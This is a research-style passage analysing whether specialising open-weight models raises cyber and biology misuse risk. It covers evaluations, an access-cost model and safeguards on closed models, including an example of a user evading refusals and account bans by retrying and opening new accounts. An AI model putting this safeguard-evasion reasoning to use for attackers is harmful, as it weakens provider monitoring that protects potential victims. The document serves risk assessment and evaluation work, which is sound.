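Thomson Reuters worked on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters that they describe as broadly comparable to the best models of November 2025. The technical team had no more than three dozen people and used at most 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs at once. It went from its first experiments with the Qwen model to the finished product in three months.

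They first changed how the model handles contested political topics. They then mid-trained it on 200 billion tokens, drawn from a pool of more than 19 trillion that included decades of news, contracts, case law and regulatory filings. After merging, they trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing a legal research report. They left out a separate stage of fine-tuning on example answers because they had found that it makes models forget quickly. Such fine-tuning is the approach that someone with little money is most likely to try.

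Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run at under 450,000 dollars for three weeks of GPU time, and that of the whole project at about 40 million dollars. The larger figure includes staff, experts, outside partners and experiments, some of which went back well before the three months began. Most of that money went on research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The final run took about 88,000 GPU-hours, with about 41 per cent spent on mid-training and 57 per cent on reinforcement learning. A smaller model, made from a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, took about 35,000 GPU-hours, which would cost less than 180,000 dollars at the same hourly price.

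The table gives the overall average and some of the scores it is based on. All the figures come from the company, and about 20 of the tests are its own.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | +5.5 |
| Legal average | 73.3 | 78.4 | +5.1 |
| Long legal tasks (Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark) | 70.6 | 85.7 | +15.1 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 | +22.3 |
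| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | +45.8 |
| General agent tasks | 85.5 | 89.1 | +3.6 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | −0.9 |
| Factuality | 76.2 | 73.7 | −2.5 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 93.4 | −2.5 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | −4.0 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 | −6.4 |

On the overall average, Thomson came within a point of Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest closed model in the comparison. But two of the 24 equally weighted scores account for more than half of its 5.5-point average gain. Political neutrality rose by 45.8 points, largely because the team had set out to change it, and long documents rose by 22.3. The other 22 scores rose by just under three points on average, though long legal tasks had a large gain of 15 points.

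Chen and colleagues call coding the only field with mild forgetting, but their results also show a drop in factuality and a larger one in robustness, which covers things like noticing that a legal question lacks essential facts. The overall average excludes adversarial testing, which measures how safely the model behaves when testers try to provoke it, not how skilled it is at attacks. The specialised model's score on this measure fell from 95.9 to 93.4, meaning it was slightly less safe.

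A company that does not usually build frontier models took a free one and improved it substantially in the company's own field. The model kept nearly all its other abilities, which is the important result for Chan and colleagues' argument. The main training run used less than a twentieth of the computing that, as Chen and colleagues point out, triggers the European Union's stricter rules for AI models.

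### From law to security

Chen and colleagues believe their approach would work in other fields and with other starting models. They tested it on law, tax and journalism. Some of the differences between those fields and security make the approach more likely to work in security, and others make it less likely.

Their own results give some reason for doubt. Scores fell on the coding tests, which are the closest to security work. On Terminal-Bench, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, the score fell from 54.0 to 48.3. However, it had already dropped to 47.7 before the legal training, in the version with changed political answers. Three of the four points lost on coding as a whole also went at that stage. Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so the whole fall comes to about five of them. The legal training seems to have done little harm to coding, but it did not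 help either, and nobody was trying to improve coding.

Data is a more serious obstacle. Thomson Reuters owns a vast archive of legal writing and employs lawyers who could write questions, correct answers and judge results, while an attacker has no comparable archive or staff. Some good security material is public, including RedSage's training set, but much of it concerns facts and procedures, and it is unclear how much such text would improve a model of this size.

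Security may be an easier field than law in another respect, because a program can check the results of many security exercises, such as capture-the-flag tasks. This suits reinforcement learning and removes one of the larger expenses, which is marking. A program cannot tell whether a legal argument is sound, so Chen and colleagues had to pay experts to write marking schemes and use 32 extra GPUs to run the models that did the marking.

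Thomson is good evidence that a capable team can specialise a very large model without ruining it, but weak evidence about how well the same approach would work for attacks. It also doesn't show that a small group could do it. States and large companies could already find 40 million dollars and three dozen specialists before Thomson. The next team would spend less because it could follow a published account, but the saving depends on how much of the research it had to repeat.

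### A simple cost model

Both sides of the dispute can use the same piece of arithmetic. Fix some level of ability that would be useful for misuse. Let S(c) be the number of people who could and would pay c dollars to get it. The cheapest existing route costs m, and a new method costs c. Before the new method, S(m) people can get the ability. Afterwards people take whichever route is cheaper, so the method adds

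S(min(m, c)) − S(m)

people. If the new method costs as much as the old route or more, the smaller of m and c is m and the result is zero.

To see what this implies, suppose that S(c) = 10,000 × 1,000/c. All the numbers here are invented. On this formula 10,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars, and the number halves whenever the price doubles. A new method then brings the price down to 10,000 dollars, which 1,000 people would pay. How many of them are new depends on m:

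| Cheapest existing route (m) | People who already had access | People the new method adds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 dollars | 100 | 900 |
| 50,000 dollars | 200 | 800 |
| 20,000 dollars | 500 | 500 |
| 10,000 dollars | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 dollars | 5,000 | 0 |

The method is the same in every row, but its effect ranges from multiplying the number of people with access by ten to making no difference.

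The price in this model includes the cost of repairing the damage when a language model forgets earlier abilities during training. Suppose training costs 10,000 dollars and repairing the damage costs another 90,000, so a working language model costs 100,000 dollars in total. A method that avoids the damage cuts the total to 10,000 dollars, even if computing gets no cheaper, and the number of people with access grows from 100 to 1,000. A paper on forgetting can therefore matter for misuse even when it contains nothing about misuse.

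The estimate also depends on the price used. The invented formula gives 22 people at Thomson's $450,000, but only 0.25, effectively nobody, at $40 million. Quoting the cost of a final training run as if it were the cost of acquiring the ability makes access look much wider than it is.

The shape of S is a generous assumption. If what people lack is data, skill or motive, S hardly rises as the price falls. For example, if only 120 people in the world have everything else they need, and 100 of them can already pay 100,000 dollars, cutting the price to 10,000 dollars adds at most 20 more. S also leaves out how much harm each person does and what defenders do with the same method.

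Publication complicates the formula further, because once one person pays for the training and puts the weights online, everyone else pays only to run the model. If running it costs 1,000 dollars, the formula gives 10,000 people. Those who see little added risk can argue that past releases have already made m very low, while those who are worried can argue that a cheaper method makes it more likely that somebody will train and release a model that isn't yet available.

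### The disagreement about m

Both sides can accept that cheaper access brings in more people. Someone who makes the three-premise argument can accept the formula and even the invented S, but says that m is already low because specialised models are free to download, ordinary add-on weights are cheap to train, and the best general open-weight models may be good enough without any specialisation. If m is 2,000 dollars, no one would be interested in a new method that costs 10,000. Chan and colleagues' argument holds only if m is well above the new price for many people.

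Much of the gap between the two sides comes from which routes each counts as equivalent. The formula compares prices for the same level of ability. If the existing route produces a model that knows more about security but reasons worse, it doesn't reach that level, so m is the higher price of a route that does, including the repairs. If a free general model already reaches that level, m is close to zero, and cleaner specialisation adds nobody to those who can afford it, however badly the older methods worked.

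The value of m also varies from person to person. Someone who only wants answers to questions about known software flaws can download any of several models today. Someone who needs a model that can complete a long task on a computer he can afford may have no cheap option if specialising a small model usually damages its reasoning. A method like Local Support Learning would make the most difference to the second person, if it works as well on his tasks as it does on multiple-choice questions.

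## Does further training create abilities or bring out ones already there?

The easiest existing way to get an ability may be to use the starting model. If a user can get the ability from the downloaded weights by asking a hundred times, a better training method only saves him the repeated attempts. The same method does more if the weights lack the ability, because it gives him something he couldn't have got from that model however many times he asked.

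Researchers disagree about whether further training usually creates new abilities or brings out ones that the model acquired in pre-training but shows only occasionally. They can test this by giving a model many attempts at the same task, because the two hypotheses predict different results.

### The repeated-attempts test

Let p be a model's chance of succeeding at a task in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

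1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers use pass@k to mean the probability that a model succeeds at least once in k tries. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a probability of 1 − 0.98^100, or 87 per cent, of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. If training raises its success rate to 20 per cent, it reaches 89 per cent in only 10 tries. The trained model needs a tenth of the tries for a similar chance of success, but it isn't doing anything the old one couldn't do.

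If training only brings out abilities the starting model already has, that model should catch up with the trained one as k, the number of tries per task, grows. If training creates abilities, the trained model should be able to do some tasks that the starting model keeps failing, however many tries it gets.

Attempts are seldom independent in practice, because a model that misunderstands a task once tends to misunderstand it again. Wallace and colleagues allow for this in their study of gpt-oss by replacing k in the formula with k^α. Attempts are independent when α is 1 and resemble each other more as α falls. At α = 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, and the example's 87 per cent chance drops to 18 per cent.

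The test also can't prove that an ability is absent. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts has about a one in 13 chance of failing 128 times in a row, and researchers often stop after 128 attempts.

### When many tries are good enough

A hundred tries can replace training only if the user can tell which try succeeded and the failures do him no harm. Both are true of someone who wants an input that crashes a program on his own computer, because he can see whether the program crashes and a failed try only uses some electricity. Training that raises the success rate per try from 2 to 20 per cent means he needs fewer tries, but he could have got the result without it.

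Breaking into a company's live network is different because any failure may set off an alarm. Suppose that defenders notice a share d of the failed attempts and that the operation ends when they do. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, leads to discovery with probability (1 − p)d, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. If he can try as often as he likes, his chance of succeeding before anyone notices is

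p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Share of failures that defenders notice | Chance of success at 2% per try | Chance of success at 20% per try |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% | 96% |
| 10% | 17% | 71% |
| 50% | 4% | 33% |
| All | 2% | 20% |

In the first row, training changes only how long the attacker has to wait. If defenders notice one failure in ten, the same training makes an operation that would probably have failed likely to succeed. For this attacker, that is in practice a new ability, even though the starting model would have passed the repeated-attempts test.

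Many attacks fall between these cases. An attacker who wants to exploit widely used software can install a copy, work through failed attempts on it in private for a week, and then try the real target once. This works less well when he needs to learn about the target's own set-up.

Asking a model for more answers doesn't help someone who can't recognise a correct one. Two out of 100 suggestions for fixing a failed experiment may be right, but a beginner without a laboratory cannot tell which two, so he needs a model that is usually right the first time.

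### Mathematics and puzzles

Most of the evidence on the two hypotheses comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did better when given few tries at a problem, but the starting models caught up when given many. The paper concludes that the starting models could already produce every line of reasoning the trained ones used.

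*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a small, clear example. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29. However, it also solved them on 23.5 per cent of single tries, so the problems were not far out of its reach. The paper adds that longer training can produce modest improvements in reasoning that seem to be new.

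*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a counter-example, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on an artificial family of tasks. Before training, the model fully solved none of the 100 test tasks, even with 128 tries at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them. Those 12,800 failures make an initial success rate of even one in a thousand very unlikely, so it is hard to describe the training as bringing out something the model was already doing.

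*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation that fits both results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning improved results at 128 tries only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Ordinary mathematics and code don't meet the first condition because pre-training data is full of them. The second condition makes sense because reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds.

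Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may also add abilities. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it widens the range of problems a model can solve when given many tries, which suggests that the model learns something new from the stronger one. The review describes the wider debate as unresolved, as does *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026).

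In computer security, further training might bring out existing knowledge while creating some of the skill needed to use it. Code, catalogues of known flaws and accounts of solved exercises are all over the web, so a general model has probably been trained on a great deal of this material. People much less often publish a full record of a long operation, including the commands that failed and what they tried next.

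### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Wallace and colleagues tested a realistic worst case in August 2025. Their hypothetical attacker had expertise in machine learning, data from the chosen field and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not have built gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model further with OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system, once for biology and once for security.

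| | Biology | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Biology questions and tasks, with a web browser | 264 capture-the-flag tasks, with a command line and a web browser |
| Compared with | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking, a version of o3 that doesn't refuse and, on some tests, human experts | The ordinary version of o3 |
| Effect of the training | Large gains on several tests | A slight gain on professional-level tasks, within the margin of error |
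| Effect of more attempts | None from taking the most popular of several answers | An estimated 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional-level tasks |
| Result against o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests, behind on the others | Never ahead |

In biology, most of the gain came from compliance and the browser, neither of which has much to do with new biological skill in the weights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four further tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

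Neither greater compliance nor browsing helped much with the security tasks. Training couldn't make gpt-oss more compliant, because it had never refused them. Even after training with the browser, it didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4 per cent.

The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks (cyber ranges), where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model, including o3, scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures had little to do with security and came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to carry out tasks with tools, which left less for them to add. They also tried training on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and letting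 gpt-oss choose the best of several next steps, but nothing they tried added more than four percentage points.

The estimate of 367 tries comes from fitting the formula with k^α to the model's results on professional-level tasks. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many tries in private, for instance when searching open-source code for flaws. They expect that needing so many tries on a live system would deter anyone who wanted to stay hidden.

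The study concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little marginal risk, but it did not give the other open models the same hostile training. The comparison therefore probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. On the other hand, the study may have missed some of gpt-oss's abilities. The training tasks included no previously unknown flaws in real software, the supporting software was simple, and the team left out continued pre-training, which might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

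The security result doesn't support either hypothesis well, because OpenAI's training neither created much ability nor brought much out, at least in that model and on those 264 tasks. Within a year, there was evidence that this isn't true of security training in general.

### Training for multi-step security tasks

Large gains did appear in 2026. In *CyberFactory*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-397B, the same starting model that Thomson Reuters used for its legal model. They tested it on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real, publicly known software flaws. The model receives a description of a flaw and the program's code, and has to build an input that triggers the flaw. A computer can check the answer by testing whether the input crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

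| Model | Parameters | Flaws reproduced in one attempt of up to an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (starting model) | 397 billion | 29.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 | About 1 trillion | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis (trained from Qwen3.5) | 397 billion | 58.1% |

All four are open-weight models and used the same supporting software. The figures are the team's own. The training material came from public flaws, so any overlap with CyberGym could have inflated the score. About six points of the 58.1 depend on how the software condenses the model's notes when they get too long. Even so, 28.5 points is a very large gain for a model that was already strong. The project was not cheap, since the team trained all of the model's weights on 256 GPUs.

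With only one attempt per task, Yang and colleagues can't establish their claim that the gain goes substantially beyond what the starting model, Qwen3.5, could already do. Qwen3.5 solves about 30 per cent of the tasks in one try. If every task were equally hard, it would solve 65 per cent within three tries, more than the trained model solves in one. If it always solved the same 30 per cent and never the rest, its score would stay at 30 per cent even after a thousand tries. The truth must lie somewhere between these cases, and finding out where would require repeated attempts by the untrained model.

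Yang and colleagues created their training examples with GLM 5.2, which they gave a written procedure for analysing flaws. Without the procedure, GLM 5.2 almost never carried out the exploration that the procedure recommends. With it, the model did so in nearly every attempt and solved 46.5 per cent of the tasks with 15 minutes per task, compared with 43.3 per cent with an hour per task and no procedure. A page of instructions can't change a model's weights, so GLM 5.2 must already have been able to take these steps. After training on the examples, Qwen3.5 followed much the same procedure without seeing the instructions.

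The model also guessed less: the share of attempts in which it submitted five or more answers fell from 10.4 to 2.0 per cent. Wrong answers carry almost no penalty on CyberGym, but an attacker who could be exposed by them would want a model that tests its work privately and submits once. It is unclear whether this habit would carry over to a live target, since the attacker often has no copy of the target to test on.

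Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, trained models for a defensive task, repairing flaws in real programs, which also takes many steps. The largest model, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, repaired 58.0 per cent of 150 test cases before this training. After training on successful repairs by OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini, it repaired 72.7 per cent, close to GPT-5.4-mini's own 74.0 per cent. The training used add-on weights and a single GPU, though the team first had to produce and check the examples.

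They also trained Gemma on its own successful repairs, which raised its score by 6.7 points to 64.7 per cent. No stronger model had supplied the solutions, so the training seems to have brought out an existing ability, making Gemma more reliable at what it already did some of the time. Learning from GPT-5.4-mini added another eight points. Some of that gain may be new ability, in line with the research on distillation.

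The smaller models show more precisely where a gain can come from. Lbath and colleagues split each score into two parts:

score = c × v + (1 − c) × u

Here c is the share of cases in which the model tested its repair after making it, v is its success rate in those cases, and u is its success rate in the others. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter model edited code repeatedly but tested the result in only 20.7 per cent of cases. Training raised this share to 82.7 per cent and roughly doubled the model's overall score, from 8.7 to 16.7 per cent at best, while v hardly changed. The model had learned to check its work but had become no better at repairing code in the cases it tested. The 31-billion-parameter model already tested its repairs in 92.7 per cent of cases before training. Its gain came mostly from v, which rose by about ten points, so it had become better at making repairs.

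After further training, the larger model also repaired ten cases that neither its original version nor GPT-5.4-mini had repaired. This suggests that training may have created new abilities, but the comparison depends on which cases each model happened to solve when tested. The published percentages imply that the original version and GPT-5.4-mini had both failed on the same 31 or so cases, and either might have solved a few of them in another run.

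*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* reports a result that supports the same conclusion. One team trained add-on weights for Qwen3-32B on 1,000 accounts of penetration tests. The model's completion rate on a standard set of penetration-testing tasks rose to 72.72 per cent, more than double its rate without the training.

These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions, but the model barely improved. Perhaps gpt-oss already worked through tasks in an orderly way, while the later starting models had more bad habits to correct. This explanation fits the 12-billion-parameter Gemma better than the 31-billion-parameter version, which already checked most of its work. The tasks also differ. Each task in CyberGym and the repair tests concerns one known flaw in code the model can read, whereas a cyber range requires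 a series of successful steps in an unfamiliar network. Strong results on the first kind of task do not show that training would have raised OpenAI's scores of zero on the second.

### MiST and the trouble with multiple choice

A specialised model also needs facts, and these are cheaper to add than the skill to carry out a long task. Ovadia and colleagues trained their two MiST models on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The eight-billion-parameter model took 57 GPU-hours and the 32-billion-parameter model took 341. At the hourly price implied by Thomson's final training run, the smaller model would cost under $300 to train and the larger under $1,800. Creating the training text and running trials would cost extra.

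Ovadia and colleagues began with 65 million tokens of expert security material, such as catalogues of flaws and official guidance. They used a general language model to rewrite this as textbook chapters, paraphrases, questions with answers and explanations, producing 936 million tokens of security text. They mixed in some general instructions to limit forgetting and used the result for mid-training, followed by fine-tuning and a final stage of training on better and worse answers.

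| Model | Starting model's security average | MiST's security average | Gain | General average before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 48.6% | 61.7% | 13.1 points | 82.5% to 85.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 54.6% | 63.2% | 8.6 points | 89.1% to 90.7% |

To find out which parts of the training mattered, the researchers trained versions of the smaller model with some parts left out. With fine-tuning but no mid-training, its security average was 57.6 per cent, nine points above the ordinary Qwen model's. With both, it was 62.4 per cent. Removing any one of the four types of rewritten text lowered the score by between 1.4 and 2.8 points. A version trained on ordinary security text did worse on nearly all the tests, even though it had about twice as much text.

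It is hard to say whether MiST learned new facts or became better at recalling old ones, because the repeated-attempts test does not work on multiple-choice questions. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 94 per cent chance of picking the right one at least once in ten tries. Most of MiST's tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no. One of the larger gains does look like new knowledge. The smaller model's score for identifying attack techniques in written reports rose from 9.4 to 57.3 per cent, and blind guessing would score poorly on that task. Some of the improvement could still come from learning the expected answer format, though.

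The scores are little evidence of how well MiST could help with attacks. Ovadia and colleagues did not test it on tool use or long tasks, and they describe the gains as better knowledge and structured analysis. One of their tests is closer to practical work. The model sees a flawed piece of code and its repaired version separately, and has to judge both correctly. The smaller MiST model did this for 10 per cent of the pairs, up from 2 per cent. Random guessing would get 25 per cent of the pairs right, so the model was mostly giving the same answer to both versions.

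### Knowledge that was never in the weights

Researchers can seldom tell whether a fact is missing from a model or merely hard to get out of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models from scratch on data they controlled. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, filters removed documents related to dual-use biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. The strictest filter removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9 per cent from the final stage.

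The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On biology questions without answer options, they scored at about chance level. The researchers had to design these tests carefully because always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice version.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, when the experiment ended. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the best of those later safeguards. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had no knowledge of the subject to bring out.

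But 300 million tokens is not much for specialising a model. MiST's mid-training used three times as many, and Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B used about 17 times as many. The attack in the experiment took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues showed that absent knowledge is far harder to restore than suppressed knowledge, but they did not show that a determined trainer with more text would fail. In a narrow and dangerous field, finding that much good text may be harder than training on it.

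A much easier way round the filter was to put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, which let the filtered models do well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and use them. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped the models from using the passage. None of the defences tested withstood further training combined with a supplied passage.

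This fits what happened with gpt-oss, where much of the gain in biology came from a browser. OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. Reducing the amount of text on a subject evidently limits what a model can do much less than removing nearly all of that text.

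A gap in a model's knowledge therefore matters less if a search can fill it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could also run the search and read the result without a model, so the model may add little. Practical knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to supply. Some of OpenAI's biology questions came from laboratory protocols that experts had used and that weren't available online. The experts also remained better than gpt-oss at finding errors in protocols, even after the model was trained to improve at this.

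Security has less of this protection, because programs, their flaws and the fixes are often public. A developer could filter texts about attacks out of the training data, but finding flaws also relies on ordinary understanding of code, which no developer would want to remove.

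## How specialised open models compare with the alternatives a misuser already has

Even where further training gives a model new ability, someone who wants to misuse it may already have access to another model that is just as good. They could download a different open-weight model, or pay for a closed one and try to get past its safeguards. How much a specialised model helps them depends on which of these they would otherwise use, and on differences that test scores don't measure.

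### Three comparisons and what they leave out

Other open-weight models are the closest substitute, because a misuser can use them on the same terms. The share of flaws reproduced by OpenAegis, the security model that Yang and colleagues trained from Qwen3.5, was 28.5 points higher than its starting model's but only 6.4 points higher than that of Kimi K2.7, an open model more than twice its size. For someone who can run Kimi K2.7, the smaller figure is the relevant measure of what OpenAegis adds. Even that may be too high, since Yang and colleagues did not give Kimi K2.7 the same training. Another limitation is that a new model can pass this comparison by merely matching earlier open models, even if those were not safe enough to release.

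A closed model may score much higher than an open one and still be nearly useless for an attack if its safeguards block requests for help. Compared with such a model, almost all the help an open model can give a misuser is additional.

Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail, so a misuser can get something between nothing and the model's full ability. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a non-refusing version of o3, which represents full ability. This comparison makes the release of gpt-oss look safer, because it treats as available a tool that many attackers could not have used freely. *Public Safety*, a chapter of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's 2024 review of open-weight models, notes that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work, and that closed models' protections might add a good deal of safety.

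The alternatives also differ in ways that no benchmark records:

| | Another open model | Closed model, safeguards hold | Closed model, safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | None if the user runs it himself | The provider can see requests | The provider can still see requests and may notice later |
| Account bans | Impossible | Possible | Possible halfway through an operation |
| Privacy | Data can stay on the user's machines | Data goes to the provider | Data goes to the provider |
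| Price | Hardware or rented computing | The provider's price | The provider's price, plus failed attempts and lost accounts |
| Permanence | A downloaded copy keeps working | The provider can change or withdraw the model | The provider can close the gap at any time |

Monitoring and bans can matter even when individual safeguards are weak. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each needing a request that the provider's safeguards might catch. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that the model complies half the time, the user repeats whatever it refuses, and one refusal in ten leads to a ban. The user's chance of completing a given step before a ban is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 91 per cent, and the chance of completing all 32 is about 5 per cent.

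That assumes he has only one account. If he can open a new one after each ban and carry on, he will lose about three accounts on average before he finishes. The protection therefore depends largely on whether the provider checks who its customers are. The example also assumes that every step looks suspicious, but much of a network attack resembles ordinary administration, so real safeguards would catch fewer steps. Still, the fact that safeguards sometimes fail does not mean that attackers have full use of the model.

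The advantages of an open model also shrink as the model grows. Few people own hardware that can run the largest models, and those who rent it depend on a company that may be able to see what they do or cut them off. NTIA's *Background*, another chapter of the 2024 review, says that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which gives legal measures such as takedown requests a better chance of working. Such controls are much harder to apply to a specialised model with eight billion parameters than to one with a trillion.

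### How far behind are the best open models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) first public analysis of the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity. It concludes that the leading open models perform about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

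AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws, reverse-engineering programs, and breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and eight require at least ten years in the field.

AISI also ran the models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

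| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models it matched on narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Lag on narrow tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Result on the simulated network | As far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | Not as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost per task, against the matching Claude model | $6.12 against $15.17 | $0.28 against $12.50 |
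| Cost of a full-length network run, against Claude Opus | $46 against $85 | $1.19 against $85 |

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on the network up to step 11, then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Which one it lacked matters for specialisation because security knowledge is cheaper to add than skill at long tasks.

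AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks. The simulated networks also have no defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. A real company would probably stop all of these models sooner.

On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the open models were much cheaper. But AISI calculated the cost from the prices that the models' own developers advertise, and someone who buys from DeepSeek at those prices sends their requests to DeepSeek. To keep the requests private, a misuser has to provide the hardware, which may cost far more. AISI itself ran the open models through other providers and warns that real computing costs may vary.

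### As released, or after further training?

AISI tested the models largely as their developers had released them. It did not look for special ways to improve their results, and it says its setup therefore "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do. Safeguards barely affected the scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, but AISI got round these refusals with little effort.

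The lag of four to seven months therefore applies to general-purpose models. A specialised open model could be closer to the frontier. Anyone who can pay for the training can make one, whereas outsiders can at most fine-tune a closed model through its provider's service, where the provider can monitor them.

It is uncertain how much specialisation would reduce GLM-5.2's lag. OpenAI's security training barely improved gpt-oss, while Yang and colleagues' training nearly doubled Qwen3.5's score at reproducing known flaws. If GLM-5.2 gained as much as Qwen3.5 did, the reduction would be more than slight. But GLM-5.2 starts from a higher level, and reproducing a known flaw is a much shorter task than crossing a network. Nobody can convert a gain on one kind of test into months of lag on another. Testing a specialised model on the same 70 tasks and the same network that AISI used for the original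 models would give a better answer.

### Kimi K3

GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model in security for only a few weeks. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

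On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, which shows that it can do so, but with so few runs its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. Four closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

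The gap was wider in exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. The test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never got the target to run the attacker's own code, which is the most serious result, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

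A misuser might not see that gap. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure everything the models could do, but the versions on sale have them switched on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the same work. A misuser therefore has to choose between a weaker model that complies and a stronger one that may not.

The security company Irregular reached a similar view of Kimi K3 after running a copy on its own machines. According to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, no publicly evaluated model could solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios at the end of 2025. Closed models solved some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 became the first open model Irregular had tested to do so. On Irregular's hardest tests, which involve research into flaws in real targets, Kimi K3 made progress but solved none.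 Irregular thinks the model's main weakness is unreliability over long operations rather than a lack of security knowledge. If so, specialising a model only by teaching it more facts would not fix that weakness.

Developers of open models may also be training them on the outputs of closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links the results to accusations that Chinese companies do this with American models, and reports that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of it. Weak exploit scores would be consistent with the accusation if the closed models had refused to write exploits, leaving none to train on. But the scores would also be consistent with Moonshot having trained the model less on exploits, so they don't establish how it was made.

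### Can the argument that cleared gpt-oss still be used?

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o3 to make two arguments, and the progress of closed models since then has strengthened one and weakened the other.

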